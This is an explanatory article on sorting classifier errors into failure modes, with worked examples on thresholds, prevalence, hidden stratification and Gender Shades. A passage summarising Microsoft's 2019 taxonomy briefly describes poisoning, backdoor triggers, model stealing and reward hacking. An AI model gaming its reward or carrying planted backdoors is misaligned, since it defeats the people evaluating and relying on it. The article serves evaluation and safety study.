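# Failure-mode taxonomies for evaluating machine learning classifiers

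## Classifiers, their errors and the purpose of sorting them

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that check X-rays for fractures or messages for threats. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy doesn't show which cases the classifier got wrong, why, or whether anyone could have noticed at the time. A failure-mode taxonomy adds some of this detail by sorting errors into kinds, so that developers know what to fix and operators know where not to rely on the classifier.

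### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most classifiers first produce a score, usually a number between 0 and 1, that expresses how likely a case is to belong to the category of interest. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory course, explains how a score becomes a category using a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter treats every email above it as spam. With the same model, a threshold of 0.5 sends both emails to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The page advises against 0.5 where spam is very rare, or where losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam through, so choosing a threshold is partly a judgment about which mistake is worse.

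Confidence, which differs slightly from the score, is the probability a classifier assigns to its own answer being right. If a two-category spam filter with a threshold of 0.5 gives an email a score of 0.03, it answers "not spam" with a confidence of 0.97. Calibration is how closely such figures match the observed share of right answers.

To check a classifier's answer, evaluators need a label, which is the category the case belongs to, as far as anyone can establish. People usually supply the labels, and they sometimes disagree. A test set is a collection of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. If the model had trained on those cases, it could score well by having memorised the answers.

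Real systems often have more than two outputs. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that platforms can allow a post, flag it automatically, remove it or send it to a human reviewer, and that reviewers have limited time. The yes-or-no filter is still the best place to start, because the basic terms for errors come from it.

### A worked example

In a fictional example, an operator tests a filter on 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are benign. The filter misses 100 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 450 of the benign ones. Of the 10,000 messages, 400 are in one recognisable dialect, and 100 of those are harmful.

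| | Filter flags the message | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 900 (right) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Benign message | 450 (false alarms) | 8,550 (right) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Evaluators call this table a confusion matrix because it shows which categories the classifier confuses with each other. "Positive" means the category that the filter looks for, here harmful messages. A miss, or false negative, is a positive case that the classifier labels negative. A false alarm, or false positive, is a negative case that the classifier labels positive. Some authors put the true categories in the columns instead of the rows, as Google's page does, so it helps to check the headings before reading a figure from the table.

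The filter gives the right answer on 900 + 8,550 = 9,450 messages, an accuracy of 94.5%. If the two error counts were swapped, so that the filter missed 450 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 100 benign ones, accuracy would still be 94.5%, but more than four times as many harmful messages would reach their targets. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of content moderation, warns that models with similar accuracy can have very different error profiles, with one prone to over-moderation and another to letting hateful content pass.

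Reading a classifier's errors can suggest improvements that counting them would not. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a classifier of toxic comments produced 118 false alarms and 120 misses on its test set. *Beyond Accuracy* treats the near-equal counts as a sign that the model favors neither class, which follows only if the toxic and harmless groups are of similar size. The false alarms were political or emotional comments that contained strong words but no harassment. The misses were comments whose toxicity was indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. A developer could use these descriptions to decide what data to add, for example by collecting more examples of indirect abuse.

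### Errors, failures and failure modes

In machine learning, an error is a wrong answer on a single case. The fictional filter made 550 of them. Engineers who work on dependable computing use the word differently, which causes confusion when the two groups read each other's work. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the presumed cause of an error, such as a flaw in the software. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from correct service. In these terms, a harmful message that reaches its target is a failure, and the error is the earlier state inside the system that led to it.

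What counts as a failure also depends on what people require of the system. Electropedia (2015), an online vocabulary of electrical and electronic terms, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". Hardly anyone requires a filter to be perfect. An operator whose human reviewers read everything afterwards may tolerate 100 misses in 1,000, while one without reviewers may not. Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, dependability failure, for when a system's individual failures are more frequent or more harmful than is acceptable, and they concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

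Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". For example, a valve can have the failure mode "does not open". Writers on machine learning add that the failure must recur. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for errors that follow a pattern, where the system tends to go wrong under particular conditions. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents, likewise requires a recurring way of departing from the intended outcome. It also asks that each mode have a name, a description and a pattern of evidence by which others can recognise it, and calls a structured catalogue of such modes a failure taxonomy.

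*Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (University of Adelaide, 2022) describes a hip-fracture model that failed on one extremely obvious fracture and also made a cluster of errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The failure on the obvious fracture is a worrying error, but it gives a hospital little to act on. The cluster is a failure mode, and a radiologist who knows about it can double-check the next patient with Paget's disease before anything goes wrong.

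Liu and colleagues also count some right answers as errors, when the classifier clearly reached them in a flawed way. They reason that such answers signal a high risk of wrong ones later. They mention the danger of a system that diagnoses skin cancer from the surgeon's ink marks instead of the lesion. Its confusion matrix would look excellent on a test set where every cancer has ink around it.

### What a taxonomy can sort by

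There are several ways to sort any set of errors, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to know. For classifiers, the four common questions are what the error is, where it occurs, how visible it is and what caused it. Mixing these questions in one scheme without telling the reader causes problems.

*Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology* mostly sorts errors by what they are. The researchers gave children's X-rays to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. They counted 11 missed fractures, most of them breaks of the wrist or lower shin in which the bone had not shifted. In 9 healthy children, the model mistook an open growth plate, the soft zone where a child's bone lengthens, for a fracture. They made one group for cases in which the model saw the break but named the wrong bone or type of fracture, and another for unsuitable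 treatment advice. These groups are more helpful than a count of misses and false alarms. But the researchers call the growth-plate errors "physiological bias", which suggests an explanation, although they observed only that nine errors looked alike.

To find where errors occur, evaluators look at slices, which are subsets of cases that share a describable property. The 400 dialect messages in the worked example are a slice. The confusion matrix for all 10,000 messages doesn't show how the filter did on them. Liu and colleagues warn that a drop in performance may show up only in such slices, while the overall figure looks normal.

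However, location is not always the best way to sort failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes failures in software built around a language model, where the operators first sorted incidents by the job or file in which they happened. They dropped that scheme because the same mechanism, such as a copied piece of code that suppressed error messages, kept turning up in unrelated jobs, and one scan for that code protected all of them. The two operators, one human and one AI, did the sorting themselves without independent checks, so the scheme may suit their system better than others. The lesson also applies only partly to classifiers, because a moderator can use the finding that a filter does badly on a particular dialect even if nobody yet knows the mechanism.

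Visibility matters because people can only correct failures they notice. Avižienis and colleagues separate failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) divides the failures of deployed AI systems more finely, by how long they take to discover. Immediate failures trigger an alert within minutes, people discover delayed failures within hours or days, and silent failures come to light weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. This is one researcher's sample and leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, so the figure is not a rate for AI systems in general.

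How visible a classifier's error is often depends on the classifier's confidence. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of how pathologists and software detect cancer growing along nerves, gives the example of a tool that calls a positive case negative with high certainty, so the pathologist gets no hint that the slide deserves a second look. False positives and false negatives may also differ in visibility. Someone whose harmless message is blocked by the fictional filter has a reason to complain, while the sender of a harmful message that got through has good reason not to report it.

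### Sorting by cause: Microsoft's 2019 scheme

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* is the best-known early attempt to sort machine learning failures by cause. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published it in November 2019, when, by their count, researchers had written more than 200 papers in two years on adversarial attacks alone. It divides failures into intentional ones, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without an adversary.

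The intentional group has eleven entries. In a perturbation attack, for example, the attacker alters the input, as when researchers added noise to an X-ray and the prediction changed from normal to abnormal. In a poisoning attack, the attacker contaminates the training data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training. Researchers built a street-sign classifier that labeled a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a certain sticker was on it. The unintentional group has six entries, including distributional shifts (changes in conditions between training and use), common corruptions such as fog or blur in an image, and incomplete testing under realistic conditions.

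"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" aims to give software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, and its draft was revised with 23 external partners. For lawyers in particular, how a failure was caused matters more than the wrong answer itself. The scheme records whether each attack involves unauthorised access in the traditional sense. Seven of the eleven do not, because the attacker only sends the model carefully chosen inputs or tampers with data it learns from, and a law against breaking into computers might not cover that. Microsoft also changed its security development process to take account of the list.

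The scheme is an awkward fit for classifier errors, though. Several of the intentional failures involve no wrong answer. In model stealing, for example, the attacker copies the model by querying it, and the model can answer every query correctly. Two of the unintentional failures, reward hacking and side effects, concern systems that learn by pursuing a reward. The phrase "formally correct" suits those systems much better than it suits a classifier that mislabels a foggy photograph, since the classifier's answer is simply wrong.

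Identifying the cause of a wrong answer is harder. Suppose the fictional filter misses a harmful message in the dialect. The developers may have trained it on too few such messages, which would make the failure unintentional, or the sender may have used an odd spelling to get around the filter, which would make it intentional. The confusion matrix counts both cases in the same cell, so telling them apart takes further investigation.

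Later work has the same difficulty. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* examined 110 images in which the model had relied on the wrong part of the picture, and attributed 38% of them to staining artifacts, 26% to overlapping cells and 16% to blur. These causes are plausible, but finding a stain in an image does not prove that a clean image would have fixed the problem. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* traces diagnostic failures to the data, the algorithm or the way clinicians use the tool. The 2019 list mostly lacks this last category, which matters because a doctor who trusts the output too readily can turn a correctable error into a harmful one.

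Microsoft has since classified failures in AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts them by the kind of harm (security or safety) and by whether the failure is new to agents, rather than by intent. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories. Some projects avoid choosing a single basis for sorting by classifying everything twice. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) classifies 1,725 risks once by origin and once by effect. The same approach works for a classifier, where a single miss can be listed under both its origin and its effect. Engineers doing a failure mode and effects analysis also add a column for severity.

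### The three main kinds of failure

Three kinds of failure are especially easy to overlook when accuracy is high, and the same wrong answer can belong to all three. A systematic miss is a concentration of misses in one slice of the data, large enough to recur on new cases from that slice. A confident error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a stated level. It tends to spread unnoticed because deployed image classifiers accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim observe in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026). Dataset-dependent performance means that a classifier does well on one collection of cases and worse on another. Sometimes this happens because the same inputs now call for different answers, a change that nobody can detect without new labels, according to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026).

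## Misses and false alarms

The fictional filter's 100 misses and 450 false alarms are counts, and both would roughly double if the operator tested twice as many messages. Evaluators turn the counts into rates to compare filters or to predict how a filter will perform elsewhere.

The miss rate is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels negative. The filter missed 100 of 1,000 harmful messages, so its miss rate is 10%. Medical papers usually report the share of positive cases that the classifier detects, here 90%, and call it sensitivity. Computer scientists call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels positive, here 450 of 9,000 harmless messages, or 5%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels negative, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 900 of 1,350, or 67%.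 Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive, 10% in this test set.

A classifier can have high precision but low sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* reports that dental software had a precision of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.25 on a mixed category of "other pathology". Everything the software flagged in this category was correct, but it missed three-quarters of the findings.

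### How prevalence changes the figures

Suppose the operator moves the filter to a platform where only 1% of messages are harmful, and both error rates stay the same. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 90. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 benign messages, which is 495. Precision drops to 90 of 585, or about 15%, although the filter hasn't changed.

| Per 10,000 messages | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
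|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 90 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | about 95% |
| Accuracy of a filter that flags nothing | 90% | 99% |

The last row shows how accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses every rare positive. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of positives and negatives. At 1% prevalence, sensitivity gets only 1% of the weight, so a filter that flags nothing is four percentage points more accurate than the real one.

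Low precision is common even where readers rarely raise false alarms. *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* covers 11,172 teeth, of which 4.0% had decay. Working without AI, the dentists had a specificity of 97.2% but a precision of only 42.4%. When results were counted by film instead of by tooth, their specificity was 61.0%, presumably because each film shows about 28 teeth and a false alarm on any of them can make the whole film count as a false alarm. A message filter's specificity would fall in the same way if an evaluator counted conversations instead of messages.

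Researchers often decide the prevalence of a test set themselves. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning based diagnosis for cysts and tumors of jaw*, tested their model on 87 films with lesions and 200 healthy ones, a prevalence of 30%. Such lesions are much rarer among ordinary dental patients. To build its dataset, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in the Automatic Diagnosis of Lesions* (2026) went through the films of 124,800 patients and ended up with 1,300 that had biopsy-confirmed findings. This gives a rough prevalence of about 1%, since not every lesion leads to a biopsy. A precision figure from a test set like Yu and colleagues' would therefore be far too optimistic for a dental practice. *Deep Learning-Assisted Localization of Cystic Lesions and Benign Tumors* used no healthy films and acknowledges that it could not measure false alarms.

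Prevalence can be lower still in screening. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest films found 209 undiagnosed cancers, about one in 2,400 films. A tool with the fictional filter's 5% false-alarm rate would have raised almost 25,000 false alarms on those films.

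### A classifier that missed every tumour

*AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *BMC Oral Health* study in which a classifier's overall accuracy hid a complete failure on one category. The researchers trained two models on panoramic radiographs (wide X-rays of both jaws) and checked the diagnoses against laboratory reports on the tissue. One model, the classifier EfficientNet-B3, sorted lesions into abscesses, cysts and tumours. The other, YOLOv8-Seg, located each lesion and then classified it.

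The classifier was right on 96.4% of its training cases but only 71.1% of 90 held-out test cases. Yesil's percentages for each type of lesion are consistent with a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours.

| | Test cases | Classifier named correctly | Second model located | Second model named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abscesses | 40 | 35 | 26 | 20 |
| Cysts | 40 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
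| Tumours | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

A classifier that never answered "tumour" could have reached 89% accuracy on this test set by getting all the abscesses and cysts right. The measured balanced accuracy was 53.3%. This metric averages the recall for each category, so the ten tumours get a third of the weight.

Yesil blames the shortage of tumour cases, and argues that when two differently built models fail on the same disease, the data are at fault. The shortage may well be the cause, but the second model's results are weak evidence for it. That model located six of the ten tumours, a larger share than of the cysts, and named the two about equally well. Ten cases are also too few to show that the classifier can never recognise a tumour, since one that recognised a quarter of all tumours would still miss ten in a row about 6% of the time. Either way, nobody should rely on the classifier to decide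 which patients need urgent attention.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

An operator can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this increases false alarms. Some content-safety filters for language models, for instance, allow more misses, while others allow more false alarms. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, works out where to set the threshold if the operator can say how bad each error is.

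Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_FA the cost of a false alarm, and suppose right answers cost nothing. Flagging the message does damage only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FA. Letting it through does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × c_miss. The operator should flag the message when letting it through would cost more:

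p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_FA

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the operator should flag even a message that is 90% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Weighting errors by how bad they are also helps to decide whether a filter is worth using at all. On the platform with 1% harmful messages, the filter can be worth using even though its precision is only 15%. If a miss counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the filter's errors total 10 × 10 + 495 = 595 per 10,000 messages, compared with 1,000 without a filter. If both errors count as 1, the totals are 505 with the filter and only 100 without it. The filter is better than no filter when a miss is more than 5.5 times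 as bad as a false alarm.

### When the scores are not true probabilities

The formula works only if about 9% of the messages that score 0.09 are harmful. Many classifiers don't meet this condition. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, which treats the features of a case as independent within each category and tends to give scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose such a filter gives a score of 0.03 to a message that has a 20% chance of being harmful. The filter lets the message through, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, when flagging it would have had an expected loss of only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

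Naive Bayes usually still ranks cases in the right order, so a different threshold can correct the problem. Elkan recommends finding it by experiment. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics and data science group in Munich, describe how to do this by trying many thresholds on labelled cases, adding up the costs at each and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. In their example, which uses German credit records, the best threshold found this way was far from the theoretical one. The slides advise using validation data or cross-validation, because the threshold can otherwise overfit one sample. Changing the threshold won't help if the scores rank cases in the wrong order.

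Accurate scores can also become inaccurate when prevalence changes. Elkan derives a correction, which is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the odds that a random message is harmful fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, and every message's odds should fall by the same factor. A message that scored 0.5 on the old platform had odds of 1, so its odds are now 1/11 and its probability of being harmful is about 0.08. That is below the threshold of 0.09, so the operator should let it through. The correction assumes that the platforms differ only in their proportions of harmful and benign messages, not in what each kind looks like.

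### Misses with and without a second reader

The harm done by a miss depends on what happens afterwards. In a screening programme, for example, software might read each X-ray, with a flag leading to a recall for further tests. Suppose an undetected cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall. If nobody else reads the X-rays, a miss is ten times as bad as a needless recall, and the threshold is 0.09. If a radiologist also reads every X-ray and catches 80% of the cancers the software missed, only one software miss in five leaves a cancer undetected. A miss is then on average twice as bad as a needless recall, and the threshold rises to about 0.33.

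If its threshold is the same, the software has the same confusion matrix in both programmes, but its misses do five times as much harm in the programme without a radiologist. A miss that the radiologist catches does not count as a service failure under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues. A programme should therefore report separate miss rates for the software and for the whole process.

How the work is divided matters as much as having a second reader. A radiologist who sees only the flagged films can reject false alarms but cannot catch misses. False alarms then do less harm while misses do as much harm as before, so the threshold for flagging a film should be lowered.

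The 80% figure also has to hold for the films that the software missed, which are probably harder than average. A reader who has already seen the software's answer may also be a poor check on it. According to Yesil's *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (2026), visual alerts can lead less experienced clinicians to agree with wrong predictions. The combined result was more encouraging in the multicentre study of early-career dentists, whose sensitivity for decayed teeth rose from 67.4% to 82.4% with AI assistance, while their specificity hardly changed. But those figures don't show how often the dentists caught something that the software had missed, which anyone running a programme with a second reader needs to know.

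### Whether the costs fit on one scale

Many people will object that nobody can say how many blocked jokes are as bad as one delivered threat. The two harms fall on different people, and the harm of a missed cancer can't be measured in afternoons wasted on false alarms. Experts make mistakes even when all the costs are in money. Elkan examines a cost table that came with a well-known set of German loan records. The table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. This mistake doesn't change the best threshold, but it gives wrong totals when someone compares groups of customers.

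The usual reply is that the operator has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.5 treats the errors as equally bad, and a spam filter with a threshold of 0.95 treats losing a legitimate email as 19 times as bad as letting a piece of spam through. Keeping the default setting also implies a ratio, since the default is usually 0.5, as *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes for the widely used library scikit-learn. Elkan adds that the costs need not be in money, and that only their ratio affects the decision when right answers cost nothing.

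Design decisions also imply a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. *AI-driven opportunistic screening for carotid atheroma calcification on dental radiographs* tests software that looks for calcium deposits in the neck arteries on dental X-rays. Adding a first-stage classifier raised precision from 0.48 to 0.93 and lowered recall from 0.97 to 0.93. The paper calls the reduction in recall modest, but the miss rate rose from 3% to 7%. The reported figures are consistent with a test set in which about a fifth of the films show deposits. Per 1,000 such films, the change removes 184 false alarms and adds 8 misses, so it is an improvement only if a miss is less than 23 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 2%, it would be an improvement if a miss were less than about 280 times as bad. The paper sensibly says that whether the trade is acceptable depends on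 how clinicians will use the tool, and it calls for tests at other prevalences.

The reply shows that refusing to discuss costs doesn't avoid the choice, but it doesn't show that anyone believes in the ratio a threshold implies. That ratio is exact only when the scores are true probabilities. One ratio also may not suit every case. Approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so Elkan lets the cost vary from one transaction to the next. An operator could likewise treat missing a death threat as worse than missing an insult. An operator who can't settle on a number can still give a range. If a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between about 0.17 and 0.05. Messages that score above or below those thresholds get the same treatment whatever the exact ratio, and the operator can send the ones in between to human reviewers.

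## Systematic misses: groups of cases a classifier keeps getting wrong

The fictional filter misses 10% of harmful messages overall, but it misses those in the dialect far more often. In the test set, it misses 60 of the 100 harmful messages in the dialect and 40 of the other 900.

| Harmful messages | Total | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All others | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
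| Whole test set | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The filter misses more than half of the threats sent in the dialect. The overall miss rate barely reflects this because only a tenth of the harmful messages are in the dialect.

### The performance gap and the margin

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define the performance gap of a slice, such as the dialect messages, as the average accuracy on all cases minus the accuracy on the slice. In their terms, a model underperforms on the slice if the gap is larger than a chosen margin:

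accuracy on all cases − accuracy on the slice > margin

They apply this to cases that share a true label, so that every error is a miss. Among harmful messages, the filter's accuracy is 90% overall and 40% in the dialect, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap shrinks if the evaluator includes benign messages. If the filter wrongly flags the usual 5% of the 300 benign dialect messages, its accuracy is about 81% on all 400 dialect messages and 94.5% on the whole test set, a gap of 13 points. With a margin of 20 points, which Johnson and colleagues use as an illustration, the dialect counts as a failure in the first calculation but not in the second.

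The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares a slice with the cases outside it. This gives a larger gap than comparing the slice with all cases, because the slice no longer lowers the figure it is compared with. For the dialect, the gap grows only from 50 to 56 points, but for a slice that contains half of all cases, it doubles.

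The margin is how much worse a slice must be before it counts as a failure. In their experiments, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit required a gap of at least 10 points, which would be too lenient for some very accurate classifiers. One hip-fracture model, discussed below, had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall and 91.1% for one type of fracture. The gap is only 7 points, but the model missed 8.9% of those fractures, almost five times its overall miss rate of 1.9%. A very small margin, however, flags slices that are only slightly worse than average or that did badly in one test by chance. As with thresholds, the choice should depend on how much harm a miss does.

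### Scattered, undecidable and difficult cases

Some misses have nothing in common. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, link misclassified cases that resemble each other, count a linked group as a failure pattern only if it reaches a minimum size, and treat the remaining errors as noise. The user sets the minimum, and so decides how much evidence a pattern needs. But a count of similar misses should come with a miss rate, since a very common kind of message will produce many similar misses even if the filter handles it well. At the 4.4% miss rate found elsewhere, the filter would still have missed four or five of the messages in the dialect, where it missed 60.

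Other misses are unavoidable because the input doesn't contain enough information to classify the case correctly. "See you after work" may be a threat from a former partner or a friendly message from a colleague, and a filter can't distinguish the two from the text alone. An X-ray of a patient lying down may not show a collapsed lung at all. More training data won't help with such cases, though more information about each case might.

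A slice can also be hard for skilled people to classify. The performance gap doesn't measure this, because it compares the classifier's results on the slice with its results on other cases, not with how well a skilled person could do on the same cases. If moderators who speak the dialect recognise 95 of the 100 harmful messages written in it, the filter is at fault for most of its 60 misses. If they recognise only 45, the messages are hard to judge. The operator shouldn't rely on the filter for the dialect in either case, but retraining it is much more likely to help in the first.

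### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets were a poor basis for comparing groups. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. They ran the programs in April and May 2017 and got these error rates:

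| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors. If "female" is the positive category, these errors are misses. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its figures are consistent with each other only if the rate is the share of each group that the program got wrong.)

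The overall error rate depends strongly on the mix of people in the test set. If the test set had IJB-A's mix and the group error rates above stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that photo quality, another possible explanation, did not fully account for the differences. The European photographs tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so they separately checked the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern was the same, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8% of the darker women in this group and nobody else. They were also careful about the cause, noting that skin color may go along with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

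### Hidden stratification

Buolamwini and Gebru chose their groups before the test, whereas *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines groups that nobody had recorded. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and position, and a model may recognise some of them much better than others. The researchers use the term hidden stratification for data that contain such unrecognised subsets.

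One example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

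The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold that flagged half of the negative films, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without. The model had probably learned to use the drain as a shortcut. Patients with a drain were already getting treatment, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

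The hip-fracture model had a milder version of the problem. The published rates imply that it missed about 12 of 643 fractures, including about 7 of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thighbone. It also missed about 10% of fractures that were hard to see.

These results don't show whether the models failed on certain subtypes because of poor training or because the subtypes were difficult. The researchers could separate the two using CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 broad categories, each with five equally common subtypes. They trained a model on the broad categories only, and on some subtypes it was more than 30 points less accurate than on the category as a whole. When they shuffled the subtype labels within each category, the variation in accuracy between subtypes fell by 66% on average, so most of it wasn't due to chance.

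They then removed three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. The dolphins in the test were no harder to recognise than before, so the missing training data must have caused the drop. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures random wrong labels also lowered accuracy on mountains, from 90% to 73%.

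Classifiers don't always do badly on rare subtypes, though. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, metal implants, which are easy to see on an X-ray, appeared in only 11% of the abnormal films, but the model had an AUC of 0.98 on them, compared with 0.91 overall. Worn joints were far more common, at 43%, but the model's AUC on them was only 0.76. Only 60% of the worn joints were originally labeled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters much to patients, since joint wear is rarely urgent or unexpected.

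### What later audits found

Some later systems did better. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial chest X-ray model trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. They treated a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant and found none for pneumothorax without a drain. This suggests that detailed labels can prevent the failure, although Seah worked for the company that sells the model, and the test films came from the same population as the training films.

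The largest drop, still within the margin, was for patients who were not upright. This was the only one of the four subgroups that the developers had not labelled in training, and the researchers take that as circumstantial evidence that labelling helps. But pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients, and sometimes invisible, so the missing labels may explain little of the drop.

*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) examined a newer version of the same product, which also judges whether doctors have placed tubes and catheters correctly. The model performed similarly on most types of device, but one thin type of catheter, which doctors insert through the arm, accounted for most of the 16 badly placed central lines it failed to flag. It also missed ten badly placed breathing tubes, and in all ten cases another device ran down the patient's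 throat to the stomach. The researchers suggest that this may be another hidden subset. However, many patients on a breathing tube also have a feeding tube, so the finding means little unless we know how often a second device appeared in films that the model judged correctly.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the companies named in "Gender Shades" later updated their face-analysis programs and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. It also cites later studies by other researchers that found similar disparities in face recognition, age estimation and emotion recognition.

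### Small slices and large numbers of slices

The filter's 60% miss rate in the dialect is an estimate from 100 messages, and another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If the observed miss rate is p in n harmful messages, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

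For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 60 misses in 100 messages, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so the filter clearly does much worse in the dialect than elsewhere. With 3 misses in 5 messages, the observed rate is also 60%, but the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. An evaluator could reasonably suspect a problem, but couldn't tell whether the filter misses a quarter of such messages or nearly all of them.

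Finding no errors in a small slice is just as inconclusive. If the filter catches all five harmful messages in a slice, the interval for its miss rate still runs from 0% to 43%. An audit that finds no failures in dozens of tiny slices therefore offers little reassurance.

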